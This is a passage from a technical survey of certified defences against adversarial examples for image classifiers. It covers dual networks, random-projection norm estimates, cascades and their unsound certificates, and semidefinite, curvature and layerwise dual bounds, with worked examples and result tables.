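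The MNIST result was a large advance in 2018. The only earlier certified error at this radius was 35%, from Raghunathan and colleagues' network with one hidden layer.

The gap between the last two columns is the share of test examples that PGD cannot break but the bound cannot certify. For the ordinary MNIST network it is 18%. Training on the bound cuts the gap to 1.7% on MNIST and 0.4% on HAR. After this training, looseness of the bound accounts for little of the certified error, and a better verifier could lower that error on MNIST by at most 1.7 points.

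The larger drawback is the rise in clean error, which more than doubled on Fashion-MNIST. Wong and Kolter saw no overfitting there and suspected that the network was too small. On HAR they also varied the radius. At ε = 0.25 the clean error was 47.7%, and the certified error of 64.5% was almost the same as the error under FGSM, the single-step attack. At ε = 1 the clean, FGSM and certified errors were all 81.80%. A network that gives every input the same answer would produce this pattern, since no perturbation can change its prediction. We therefore can't tell from certified error alone whether a network has learned anything useful.

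### A dual layer for every operation

Wong and Kolter's derivation covers plain stacks of linear layers and ReLUs. Most modern image networks also have skip connections, which pass a layer's output directly to a later layer, bypassing those in between. Wong and colleagues extend the method to these networks by treating each operation separately.

Take an operation f with input z, and let ν_in and ν_out be the multipliers on its input and output. Its contribution to the bound is

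min over z of [ν_in·z − ν_out·f(z)].

This minimum is the negative of the conjugate of −ν_out·f(z), evaluated at −ν_in. A dual layer consists of a rule for computing ν_in from ν_out and a lower bound on the minimum that holds when ν_in is computed this way.

For a linear operation Wz + b, the minimum is minus infinity unless ν_in = Wᵀν_out. Setting ν_in this way leaves −ν_out·b, the bias term of J, and the bound is exact. For a ReLU, ν_in is ν_out multiplied by the fixed slope (0, 1 or u/(u − ℓ)), and the bound is the relaxation term ℓ·max(0, ν_in) for each unstable unit. Stacking these two dual layers reproduces the dual network for plain stacks of linear and ReLU layers.

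If z feeds several operations, the minimum contains one ν_out·f(z) term for each, and the multipliers that come back from them add up. A residual block, the standard unit with a skip connection, computes

z + W₂·max(0, W₁z + b₁) + b₂.

In the dual of a residual block, ν_out travels back along two paths. The skip connection returns it unchanged, while the other path multiplies it by W₂ᵀ, then the ReLU slopes, then W₁ᵀ. The multiplier on z is the sum of the two results. Gradients flow back through the block along the same two paths.

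A block with a single unit shows why it matters that the two paths meet. Let the block compute z − 0.5·max(0, z), where z is the input itself, with x = 0.2 and ε = 0.5. Then z lies between −0.3 and 0.7, and the unstable unit has slope 0.7. To bound the lowest output:

- the multiplier at the output is −1, and the skip path returns −1;
- the other path multiplies −1 by the weight −0.5 and by the slope 0.7, returning 0.35, with a relaxation charge of −0.3 × 0.35 = −0.105;
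- the sum at the input is −0.65.

The bound is 0.65 × 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.65 − 0.105 = −0.30, which equals the true minimum, reached at z = −0.3. Interval arithmetic gives −0.3 − 0.35 = −0.65 because it bounds the two paths separately, combining the lowest z on the skip path with the highest z on the other.

Software can assemble a whole network's dual from a library of dual layers, much as automatic differentiation assembles gradients. Wong and colleagues derive a dual layer for the hardtanh function, which clips its input to the range from −1 to 1, and another for batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's input using averages over the batch and is linear once those averages are fixed. They found that batch normalisation can help training converge but makes the bound worse, because it centres the units' inputs near zero, where ReLUs are unstable.

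### Estimating the norms from random projections

Dual layers do not reduce the quadratic computation needed for the ℓ1 norm and the relaxation term. Wong and colleagues estimate these two quantities during training, using a property of the Cauchy distribution. This distribution has a single peak like the normal distribution, but its extreme values are so frequent that it has no mean.

Let v be a vector and let R be a random vector of the same length with independent standard Cauchy entries. Then v·R also has a Cauchy distribution, ‖v‖₁ times as wide. Half of all standard Cauchy draws lie between −1 and 1, so |v·R| is below ‖v‖₁ half the time. The median of |v·R| over r separate draws of R therefore estimates ‖v‖₁.

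Let v = (−0.2, −1.6), the vector ν̂₀ from the earlier example with two hidden units and fixed slopes. Its ℓ1 norm is 1.8. Suppose r = 5 and the draws are those in the table.

| R | \|v·R\| |
|---|---|
| (0.5, −1.3) | 1.98 |
| (−3.1, 0.4) | 0.02 |
| (1.4, 2.6) | 4.44 |
| (−0.7, −0.3) | 0.62 |
| (12, −9) | 12.00 |

The median is 1.98, an overestimate of 10%. The mean is 3.81, more than twice the true norm, because of one extreme draw. More draws make the median more accurate but not the mean, because extreme draws keep occurring.

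The estimate saves computation in large networks, though not when v has only two entries. With the slopes fixed, the dual network is a linear map, so passing a random vector R once from the input up through the layers gives v·R for every unit in each layer, even though v differs from unit to unit. The exact method needs one such pass for each input dimension, whereas the estimate needs r passes in total.

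The relaxation charge takes one more step. Since max(0, ν) = (|ν| + ν)/2 and every ℓ in the sum is negative,

Σ ℓ·max(0, ν) = ½(Σ ℓν − Σ |ℓν|).

The first sum on the right is linear in ν, so one extra vector is enough to compute it for all units. The second is an ℓ1 norm, so we can estimate it with r Cauchy vectors, scaled by ℓ and set to zero at the stable units.

Each hidden layer adds r + 1 vectors, however many units it has, so with r fixed, computation grows linearly with the number of hidden units. The small MNIST network has three hidden layers, so with r = 50 it needs 50 + 3 × 51 = 203 vectors, whereas the exact calculation can need up to 5,588. Memory use also falls, because the gradient passes only through the entries that supply the medians.

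The estimates are noisy, but this does little harm to training. Wong and colleagues trained the small network on MNIST at ε = 0.1 and reached a certified error of 4.48% with the exact bound and 4.99% with 50 projections. Even 10 projections gave comparable test error. The gap between training and test error also shrank with projections, which they attribute to the extra noise. For an ℓ2 adversary, the dual norm is ℓ2, which can be estimated in the same way with random vectors from the normal distribution.

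### Does an estimate count as a proof?

The median can fall below the true norm, which makes J too high. A NeurIPS 2018 reviewer of the paper by Wong and colleagues objected that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound. The reviewer doubted that the method deserved the name "provable defense" and proposed the title "Scaling adversarial defenses with statistical guarantees".

The paper's answer is that the projections are for training and the certificates can come from the exact bound at test time. After the rebuttal, the reviewer accepted that a probabilistic estimator is unnecessary at test time but still asked the authors to stress that the guarantee is probabilistic, and the paper kept its title.

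The reply is right about the certificates, because a proof about a finished network depends only on its weights. The objection does hold for any network too large for the exact calculation, and for the training loss, which is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss at each step.

For such networks, Wong and colleagues offer a bound that holds with high probability. It replaces the median with the geometric mean of the r values, whose chance of falling far below the true norm has a known limit, and multiplies the result by a safety factor. All the estimates in the calculation have to hold at once, and their MNIST example needs 6,572 of them. To keep the total chance of failure at 1%, they take the largest of 10 estimates for each norm, each from 200 projections, and multiply it by 1/(1 − 0.22), an increase of about 28%. This requires 2,000 projections per norm, compared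 with 50 in training, and makes the bound noticeably looser. The 1% applies to each image separately, so up to 100 of the bounds could be expected to be invalid in a test set of 10,000 images.

### Larger networks and over-regularisation

The computation scaled linearly, which made it feasible to train on CIFAR-10. Wong and colleagues compared the small network with a larger convolutional network and a residual network. On CIFAR-10, they raised ε from 0.001 to its final value over the first 20 of 60 epochs. All results below come from training with 50 projections.

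| Data set | ε | Network | Hidden units | Clean error | Certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | Small | 4,804 | 1.37% | 4.99% |
| MNIST | 0.1 | Large | 28,064 | 1.08% | 3.67% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Small | 4,804 | 14.87% | 43.10% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | Large | 28,064 | 12.61% | 45.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Small | 6,244 | 38.91% | 52.75% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Large | 62,464 | 31.28% | 46.59% |
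| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 31.72% | 46.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Small | 6,244 | 72.24% | 79.25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Large | 62,464 | 80.56% | 83.43% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Residual | 107,496 | 71.33% | 78.22% |

The best earlier certified error on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 80%, so 46.1% was a large improvement. These radii are still standard. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), for example, reports results at all four.

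Larger networks do not consistently do better. At the two smaller radii, the large network has a lower certified error than the small one, but the residual network improves on the large one by only half a percentage point. At the two larger radii, the large network does worse than the small one. At 8/255, the residual network misclassifies 71% of unaltered test images. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained network, which has no certificate, had a lower error even under attack, about 54% at the same radius.

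Wong and colleagues attribute the problem to over-regularisation. The term ε‖ν̂₀‖₁ acts as an ℓ1 penalty. In a network with one hidden layer, ν̂₀ is the product of the two weight matrices with the ReLU slopes between them, so the robust loss penalises the absolute size of that product, with the radius ε as the coefficient. Such penalties tend to drive weights to exactly zero, and a larger radius strengthens this effect. Wong and colleagues report that many filters in their networks became identically zero, even when the networks had plenty of capacity.

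The effect was already visible in the first MNIST network. Wong shows that for a typical training image, at least 90 of the 100 units in the last hidden layer were inactive throughout the ball, and only a handful were unstable. This makes the bound tight and quick to compute. But a unit that is inactive throughout the ball also contributes nothing to classifying that image. The optimiser can lower the robust loss by switching units off, and at a large radius this may be easier than learning features that survive the perturbation.

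Eight years later, the main complaint about training on bounds alone is still that it lowers clean accuracy. According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), the best methods now use losses that combine a bound with the result of an attack.

### Cascades and their unsound certificate

As a remedy, Wong and colleagues proposed using several networks in a cascade. They train one network on the robust loss, remove every training example that it certifies, train a second network on the remaining examples, and so on. At test time, an input goes through the networks in order, and the first certified prediction is used as the answer.

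Later networks in a cascade train only on examples that earlier ones failed to certify, and their answers count only when they come with a certificate. Each network therefore has to handle only part of the data, and the reported certified errors fell. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, a cascade of residual networks lowered the certified error from 46.1% to 36.4%. On MNIST at 0.1, a cascade of small networks reached 3.1%, compared with 5.8% in the first paper. Clean error rose, however, from 31.7% to 35.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 1.4% to 3.1% on MNIST. This was expected, since a cascade in effect forces the two kinds of error to match.

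The certificates turned out to be invalid. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers*, prove that a cascade can certify an input and still change its answer within the radius, even if every network in it has a sound certificate. Their counterexample needs two networks and two nearby inputs:

- at x, network 1 cannot certify its prediction, so network 2 answers "cat", with a certificate;
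- at x′, which is within ε of x, network 1 certifies "dog", so the cascade answers "dog".

Both guarantees hold, since network 2 predicts "cat" at both inputs and network 1 predicts "dog" at both. But network 2's guarantee doesn't cover which network's prediction is used at x′, and the adversary can influence that choice.

Mangal and colleagues turned this into an attack. It searches the ball for an input at which the cascade switches to a network with a different prediction, or at which no network can certify its prediction and the cascade defaults to the last one. They ran the attack on the cascades that Wong and colleagues had released.

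| Cascade | Best single network, certified error | Cascade, claimed certified error | Cascade, attack error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.1, small, exact training | 4.46% | 3.67% | 88.83% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255, large | 47.35% | 35.13% | 41.85% |

If the certificate is sound, the attack error cannot exceed the certified error. The MNIST cascade is far less robust than its best member alone, probably in part because the last network, trained only on the examples left over from the others, classifies ordinary digits poorly. On CIFAR-10 the problem is less severe, and the cascade may still be more robust than the single network, but there is no proof of that.

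Mangal and colleagues did not attack the residual cascade behind the 36.4% figure, because only one of its networks was public. But their theorem applies to the procedure that produced the figure, so 36.4% is not a guaranteed bound. The paper's lowest certified error for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 that remains valid is 46.1%, from the single residual network.

Wong's thesis gives a slightly changed version of the algorithm that prevents conflicting certified answers. The cascade withholds its certificate as soon as a network's prediction for the input differs from network 1's. In the counterexample, network 1 predicts "dog" at x and network 2 predicts "cat", so x would get no certificate. The adversary can still move a certified input to a point where the cascade gives no answer, but not to one where it certifies a different class. The extra check can only raise the certified error or leave it unchanged,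 but the thesis reports the same cascade errors as the 2018 paper.

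## Semidefinite and curvature-based duals

Wong and Kolter's dual network relaxes each ReLU separately, so the bound can combine outputs that no single input produces. Two other duals avoid treating the units one by one. Raghunathan and colleagues bound how steeply the margin can change in a network with one hidden layer, using a semidefinite programme that involves all the hidden units at once. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) bounds the margin's curvature, so its dual needs only one variable.

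### From the worst margin to a semidefinite programme

Let f(x) be the rival's score minus the true class's score. This is the margin with its sign reversed, so the adversary wants f to be large, and an upper bound on f is a lower bound on the margin. With one hidden layer and no biases,

f(x) = v·σ(Wx),

where W holds the hidden units' weights, v is the difference between the two classes' output weights, and σ is an activation function whose slope stays between 0 and 1, as a ReLU's does.

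Moving from x to x + δ changes f by the accumulated slope along the way. By the definition of the dual norm, an ℓ∞ adversary gains at most ε times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + ε · (the largest ‖∇f‖₁ in the ball).

FGSM uses the same formula with only the gradient at x, so it is an approximation. Training can shrink that gradient while leaving the function sharply curved nearby. Using the largest gradient anywhere in the ball avoids this problem, but finding it is intractable.

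The gradient depends on the input only through the slopes of the hidden units. If s lists those slopes, the gradient is Wᵀdiag(v)s. Raghunathan and colleagues let each entry of s take any value from 0 to 1, whether or not some input produces that combination, and write the ℓ1 norm as a maximum over a vector t with entries between −1 and 1. This gives a quadratic programme:

max over s and t of tᵀWᵀdiag(v)s.

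The input x no longer appears in the programme, which bounds the gradient at every possible input, not only at those in the ball. The resulting bound therefore subtracts the same multiple of ε from every example's margin.

This programme is still hard to solve. It resembles MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. Goemans and Williamson found a good relaxation of MAXCUT in 1995, and the same idea works here. Rescale the slopes so that s also runs from −1 to 1, and stack the unknowns into one vector y = (1, s, t). The objective becomes ¼yᵀMy, where the symmetric matrix M contains only products of weights. It depends on y only through the products yᵢyⱼ, which form the matrix P = yyᵀ. This matrix has three properties:

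- it is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues;
- its diagonal entries are at most 1;
- it has rank one.

Only the rank condition is non-convex. Dropping it leaves a semidefinite programme, which maximises ⟨M, P⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries. The final bound is

f(x + δ) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) · max ⟨M, P⟩.

The earlier network with two hidden units shows how much each step loses. There, x = (0.6, 0.2), ε = 0.5 and the margin is 1.25. The largest gradient norm is 2, so the gradient bound gives a margin of 1.25 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.25, which is exact, and the quadratic programme gives the same value. The semidefinite relaxation replaces the 2 with 1 + √2 ≈ 2.41, which lowers the bound to 0.04. This is still positive, so it certifies the input, which Wong and Kolter's fixed slopes failed to do.

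The order reverses for the two units that always cancel, so neither kind of bound is always tighter. The units' combined gradient is zero, but the quadratic programme allows one slope to be 1 while the other is 0. At ε = 0.2, the programme gives a margin of 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15, compared with −0.05 from the triangle relaxation.

### A dual that needs one eigenvalue

Attach a price qⱼ to each of the D diagonal constraints, where D is the number of inputs plus the number of hidden units plus one. Let e⁺ stand for a matrix's largest eigenvalue, or 0 if that eigenvalue is negative. Then for any q,

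max ⟨M, P⟩ ≤ D·e⁺(M − diag(q)) + Σ max(qⱼ, 0).

The inequality follows from writing ⟨M, P⟩ as the sum of ⟨M − diag(q), P⟩ and Σ qⱼPⱼⱼ. The diagonal entries of P lie between 0 and 1, so their sum is at most D. The first term is therefore at most D times the largest eigenvalue of M − diag(q), and the second is at most the sum of the positive entries of q. The two sides of the inequality are equal at the best q.

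The smallest case has one input and one ReLU, with both weights equal to 1, so f(x) = max(0, x) and D = 3. The rows of M are (0, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0).

| Prices q | e⁺ | 3 × e⁺ | Sum of prices | Bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 1.41 | 4.24 | 0 | f(x) + 1.06ε |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.41 | 1.24 | 3 | f(x) + 1.06ε |
| (1, 1, 2) | 0 | 0 | 4 | f(x) + ε |
| (2, 2, 2) | 0 | 0 | 6 | f(x) + 1.5ε |

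All four bounds are valid. Raising the three dual variables together doesn't improve the bound, because the decrease in the eigenvalue term only offsets the amount they add. The improvement comes from making the dual variable for t twice as large as the other two, since t multiplies both of the other variables.

The bound f(x) + ε is exact for any x ≥ 0, where the adversary can raise the output by ε. At x = −1 with ε = 0.5, however, the unit stays off throughout the ball, so f stays at 0 while the bound is 0.5. The bound is loose here because it covers the gradient at every input, including those outside the ball.

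### Training the weights and prices together

Raghunathan and colleagues add the dual bound to an ordinary classification loss and minimise

Σ loss(x, y) + Σ β·[ D·e⁺(M − diag(q)) + Σ max(qⱼ, 0) ]

over the weights and the prices at once. The second sum runs over pairs of classes, each with its own M, q and coefficient β.

In its original form, the semidefinite programme is a maximisation nested inside the minimisation over the weights, and every training step would have to solve it. Its dual is a minimisation, so one gradient step can improve the weights and the dual variables together. If u is the unit eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue, the gradient of that eigenvalue with respect to M is uuᵀ, so computing it for each pair of classes takes only one eigenvector. Ten classes make 45 pairs, so to save time, each step picks one class at random and updates only the nine pairs that include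 it.

The penalty is outside the classification loss, unlike the bounds in Wong and Kolter's robust loss, so it acts like ordinary weight decay. The objective doesn't include the radius, and β controls the penalty's strength instead. Raghunathan and colleagues first used one β for all pairs. They got lower certified and attack errors by giving more weight to the pairs that most often had the worst bound, updating these weights every 20 epochs.

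Any choice of the dual variables q gives a valid bound, so their current values provide a certificate at every stage of training. The certificates from the final values were almost as good as those from solving the semidefinite programmes fully. Certifying a new input then takes one forward pass and one subtraction for each other class.

### Each network fails the other's certificate

On MNIST with ε = 0.1, this method trained a network with 500 hidden units to a clean error of 4.2%, a PGD error of about 15% and a certified error of 35%. Larger hidden layers did not help much. PGD training on the same architecture gave a lower PGD error of 11% but a far higher certified error. Raghunathan and colleagues also tried penalising the simpler spectral and Frobenius norms of the weights. Those networks had PGD errors above 35%, which is worse than the semidefinite network's certified bound for any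 attack within ε.

Wong and Kolter supplied a network with the same architecture, trained on their linear-programming bound. Each network could then be tested with both certificates.

| Network | Attack error (PGD) | Certified error, semidefinite bound | Certified error, linear-programming bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDP-NN, trained on the semidefinite bound | 15% | 35% | 99% |
| LP-NN, trained on the linear-programming bound | 22% | 93% | 26% |

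With the wrong certificate, both networks appear to have almost no robustness, although PGD finds adversarial examples for no more than 22% of images on either one. Later the same year, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) re-examined the two networks and explained why. The linear-programming bound is tight when few ReLUs are unstable, but for a typical image, 75% of SDP-NN's hidden units were unstable, compared with about 20% of LP-NN's. The gradient bound is loose for any network whose gradient is small near real images but large elsewhere, and nothing in LP-NN's training discouraged this.

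The same paper introduces a different semidefinite relaxation, which works at any depth and takes account of where x is. It replaces h = max(0, a) with three conditions:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ a, h(h − a) = 0.

Quadratic constraints can describe a ReLU exactly. The semidefinite relaxation puts all the products of unknowns into a positive semidefinite matrix and drops the rank condition. For a single ReLU this is looser than the triangle relaxation, but it links units that share inputs. Suppose two units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂), and each input lies between −ε and ε. The sum of their outputs can reach 2ε. The triangle relaxation allows 3ε because it lets both outputs reach the upper edges of their triangles at once. The semidefinite relaxation allows about 2.41ε.

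On 1,000 test images, the new relaxation gave a certified error of 20% for both SDP-NN and LP-NN, lower than the figures from the bounds used to train them. It also gave 18% for a four-layer network trained with PGD, for which the linear-programming bound certified nothing.

So at least 15 of the 35 percentage points in SDP-NN's original certified error came from the looseness of the certificate. Training on that loose bound still produced a network with a true worst-case error of at most 20% on those images. A loose bound can evidently be useful for training if lowering it also makes the network more robust. But each method makes a network robust in a different way: LP-NN has few unstable units, and SDP-NN has small gradients everywhere. If a bound was not used to train a network, a high certified error from that bound is therefore weak evidence that the network is fragile.

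### Bounding curvature with one dual variable

Dualising only the radius constraint, with a single multiplier μ, leaves a hard minimisation over δ through the whole network. Singla and Feizi make this minimisation tractable for ℓ2 adversaries by bounding the network's curvature.

The Hessian of the margin is the matrix of its second derivatives, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the margin bends in different directions. Suppose that they lie between −K and K at every input. With m for the margin, the dual function is

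g(μ) = min over δ of [ m(x + δ) + (μ/2)(‖δ‖₂² − ε²) ].

The penalty adds μ to every eigenvalue. If μ is at least K, none of the resulting eigenvalues is negative, so the function in brackets is convex and a gradient method can find its minimum. The largest g(μ) over all μ ≥ K is then a guaranteed lower bound on the margin.

The bound is sometimes exact, and this is easy to check. If the minimising δ at the best μ has length ε, the penalty is zero and g(μ) is the margin at an input the adversary can use, so δ is provably the worst perturbation. The margin's gradient at that input has length με, so this can happen only where the margin is steep relative to its curvature bound, with a slope of at least Kε.

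For the one-dimensional margin 1 − 2δ − δ² with ε = 0.2, the worst value is 0.56, at δ = 0.2. The second derivative is −2, so K = 2 is the best possible curvature bound. It permits μ = 12, where the minimum falls at δ = 0.2 and g(12) = 0.56. If a cruder calculation had given K = 20, the smallest permitted μ would be 20. The minimum would then fall inside the ball, at δ = 0.11, and the bound would be 0.49, which is still valid but no longer exact.

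The search itself has two nested loops. For a fixed μ, the inner loop moves the current point z up to 20 times by the rule

z ← (Kz + μx − ∇m(z)) / (K + μ).

The outer loop then raises μ if z lies outside the ball and lowers it if z lies inside, halving the interval up to 30 times. A similar one-variable dual bounds the distance from x to the decision boundary, which gives each input its own certified radius.

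All of this depends on the curvature bound K. With one hidden layer, the Hessian is a product of weight matrices and the second derivatives of the activations, and only those derivatives vary with the input. They are bounded for sigmoid, tanh and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU. A ReLU's slope jumps at zero, so no finite K exists for it. For deeper networks, Singla and Feizi multiply the norms of the weight matrices, which is quick to compute but gives a looser bound as layers are added.

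Their training rule is to minimise

L(θ, x + δ, y) + βK,

where δ comes from the dual search against the rival class with the second-highest score. The first term is adversarial training, and the second keeps the curvature low. They complement each other, because low curvature makes it more likely that the search finds the true worst perturbation. In a three-layer sigmoid network on MNIST at ε = 0.5, the search gave a provably worst perturbation for none of the inputs after ordinary training and for all of them after training with the curvature penalty alone. Clean error rose from 1.5% to 2.4%.

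The table compares the full method with that of Wong and colleagues on MNIST, at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. All the networks are fully connected, with 1,024 units per hidden layer.

| Layers | Curvature training, clean error | Curvature training, certified error | Wong and colleagues, clean error | Wong and colleagues, certified error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3% | 30.2% | 10.7% | 55.7% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 42.2% | 10.9% | 55.8% |
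| 4 | 4.4% | 46.8% | 9.8% | 55.3% |

Curvature training does better on both measures, as it did on Fashion-MNIST. However, unless they state otherwise, Singla and Feizi compute certificates only against the class with the second-highest score. These certificates do not rule out a change to a third class, so the certified errors could be higher than the table shows.

The advantage also shrinks as networks get deeper, because the bound on K loosens. Singla and Feizi leave CIFAR-10 out of this comparison because shallow, fully connected networks perform poorly on it. Like the other bounds, this one works only for networks trained to suit it. At ε = 0.5, a three-layer network had a certified error of 100% after ordinary training and about 12% after training with a small curvature penalty. PGD training does not have the same effect because it leaves the curvature high.

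### Semidefinite duals in deep networks

Since 2018, researchers have used semidefinite duals mostly to verify networks after training. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) rewrites the dual of the multi-layer relaxation as an eigenvalue problem much like the original one. Its solver never stores the large matrix, because finding the extreme eigenvalue requires only matrix-vector products, which forward and backward passes through the network can compute. Memory use therefore grows linearly with the number of units, and the solver can stop at any point with a valid bound.

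They applied this to convolutional networks that had received only adversarial training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the certified error fell from 99% with linear programming to 12%. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it fell from 94% to 60%. *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* (2022) reports an even smaller gap between certified error (23.8%) and attack error (22.6%) for one adversarially trained model.

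*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a semidefinite dual to improve a faster kind of verifier, which passes linear bounds through the network layer by layer. These verifiers construct their bounds for a box, so they first enclose an n-dimensional ℓ2 ball in a box whose corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of the linear bounds but uses the dual to compute offsets that hold for the ball itself. This adds one dual variable per layer, compared with about n² in a full semidefinite programme.

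A two-input example shows the semidefinite dual's gain over the box method. On the disc of radius 1, the minimum of −max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂) is −1.41. Both methods bound this function from below by −½x₁ − ½x₂ minus an offset. The box method requires an offset of 1, which gives a lower bound of −1.71. The semidefinite dual reduces the offset to 0.71, which gives the exact minimum of −1.41. The two offsets are the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms of (½, ½).

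On a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 units and an ℓ2 radius of 8/255, SDP-CROWN had a certified error of 36.5%, compared with 97.5% for the same verifier without the new offsets. The attack error was 27.5%. Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their test networks to limit how fast the outputs can change, because the certificates would otherwise have been meaningless. Multiplying the layers' norms gave a certified error of 52.5% on this network, far better than the ordinary linear bounds. The training had therefore prepared the network for verification here too, though it did not minimise SDP-CROWN's own bound.

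Full semidefinite programmes remain hard to scale. Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026), in *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, reduce the work by covering all the rival classes in one programme and removing stable units from it. They still describe depth as a difficulty, because the relaxation is looser and the programmes are larger in deeper networks.

Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, are an exception because they trained with a multi-layer semidefinite dual, though on a very small scale. Their data are points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the network must provably classify every point on the inner sphere correctly. Their algorithm treats the dual bound as a constraint on training and cycles through updating the dual variables, removing negative eigenvalues to restore the semidefinite condition, and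 taking a gradient step on the weights.

The largest network, with 40 inputs and 240 hidden units in two layers, met the requirement with an overall accuracy of 91.8%. When Soletskyi and Dalrymple replaced the spheres with the surfaces of ℓ∞ boxes, accuracy fell from 98.6% with two inputs to 61.7% with five, close to guessing. They suspect that the bound becomes too loose to guide training, because its gap from the true maximum grows with the number of inputs for ℓ∞ but hardly grows for ℓ2.

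## Layer multipliers predicted by a second network

Semidefinite duals are tight because they link the hidden units to one another, but these links also make them hard to scale. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* (Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues, 2018) instead separates each layer from the next. Its dual has a multiplier for every equation in the network, and any values of these multipliers give a valid bound. Because of this, *Training Verified Learners with Learned Verifiers* (Dvijotham, Gowal and colleagues, 2018) could train a second neural network to output the multipliers.

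### Separating the layers

Count a linear layer and the activation that follows it as two operations, and number the operations from 1 to N. Operation k computes zₖ = fₖ(zₖ₋₁), where z₀ is the perturbed input and z_N holds the class scores. Interval arithmetic supplies a lower limit ℓₖ and an upper limit uₖ for every zₖ during an ordinary forward pass. Attach a vector of multipliers λₖ to each equation and add it to the margin:

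c·z_N + Σₖ λₖ·(zₖ − fₖ(zₖ₋₁)).

Minimising over all the z's without enforcing the equations, subject only to the ball around x and the limits, gives g(λ). By weak duality, g(λ) cannot exceed the true smallest margin for any λ, so the multipliers need no constraints.

Collecting the terms that contain each z splits the minimisation into independent pieces:

- for the scores, (c + λ_N)·z_N;
- for each zₖ in between, λₖ·zₖ − λₖ₊₁·fₖ₊₁(zₖ);
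- for the input, −λ₁·f₁(z₀).

If the next operation is linear, the whole piece is linear, and it is minimized with each coordinate at its lower limit ℓ or upper limit u. If the next operation is a ReLU, each unit's piece consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so comparing its values at ℓ, 0 and u gives the minimum. The input piece is linear over a norm ball, so the dual norm gives its minimum.

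The derivation does not require piecewise linear activations, only a way to solve the one-variable problem for each unit. For a sigmoid s(z), the minimum is either at one of the two limits on z or at a point between them where the slope of the function being minimized is zero. For example, if that function is 0.16z − s(z), with z between −3 and 3, its slope is zero where the sigmoid's slope, s(1 − s), equals 0.16. This happens when s is 0.2 or 0.8, at z = −1.39 and z = 1.39. Comparing these two points and the two limits gives a minimum of −0.58, at z = 1.39. Tanh works in the same way. For max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several inputs, the method assumes in turn that each input is the largest, solves the one-variable problem that remains, and keeps the lowest answer. For an activation with no such formula, Dvijotham and colleagues cut the interval into short pieces and bound each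 piece separately.

The method also allows different kinds of adversary, since the input piece only requires minimising a linear function over the allowed inputs. This is easy even if the adversary may change at most a given number of pixels, because it is best to change those with the largest individual effects.

The limits on the z's are redundant in the original problem, but the dual depends on them. Without limits, a linear piece would have a minimum of minus infinity unless its coefficient were zero. This condition fixes the last layer's multipliers at −c in Wong and Kolter's dual and ties those of each other layer to the layer above. Their backward pass enforces these conditions, but optimising the free slopes is then a non-convex problem. With limits on every z, g(λ) is finite everywhere and concave, so a subgradient method, a form of gradient ascent for functions with kinks, can raise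 the bound towards its best value. Stopping the method early still gives a valid bound.

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the best λ gives the same bound as Ehlers's linear programme if both use the same limits. So the layerwise dual is no tighter for ReLUs, but it is more general and easier to optimise. Their experiments therefore focused on tanh and sigmoid networks, with five minutes of computation for each image and rival class. The bounds nearly matched the best attacks for pixel changes of up to about two out of 255 levels.

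### From the interval bound to the linear programme

The earlier network with two hidden units shows what the multipliers contribute. Its margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, plus 0.85. Interval arithmetic puts the units' inputs in [−0.2, 1.8] and [−0.6, 1.4] and the margin in [−0.55, 2.65]. The network needs five multipliers: one for the margin, two for the units' outputs and two for their inputs.

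| | All zero | Rough guess | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ for the margin | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| λ for the units' outputs | 0, 0 | −0.9, 1.1 | −1, 1 |
| λ for the units' inputs | 0, 0 | −0.6, 0.8 | −0.7, 0.7 |
| Constant | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Minimum of the margin piece | −0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the output pieces | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the first ReLU piece | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minimum of the second ReLU piece | 0 | −0.48 | −0.42 |
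| Minimum of the input piece | 0 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| Lower bound on the margin | −0.55 | −0.27 | 0.01 |

When every multiplier is zero, only the margin remains, and its minimum is the interval bound of −0.55. The best multipliers give a bound of 0.01, which equals the minimum of the linear programme and certifies the input. In the column for the best multipliers, the second ReLU piece is −max(0, a₂) + 0.7a₂, where a₂ is the second unit's input. This piece equals −0.42 at both limits of a₂ and 0 at the bend. The input piece is 1.4 times the input's second coordinate, whose minimum is −0.3.

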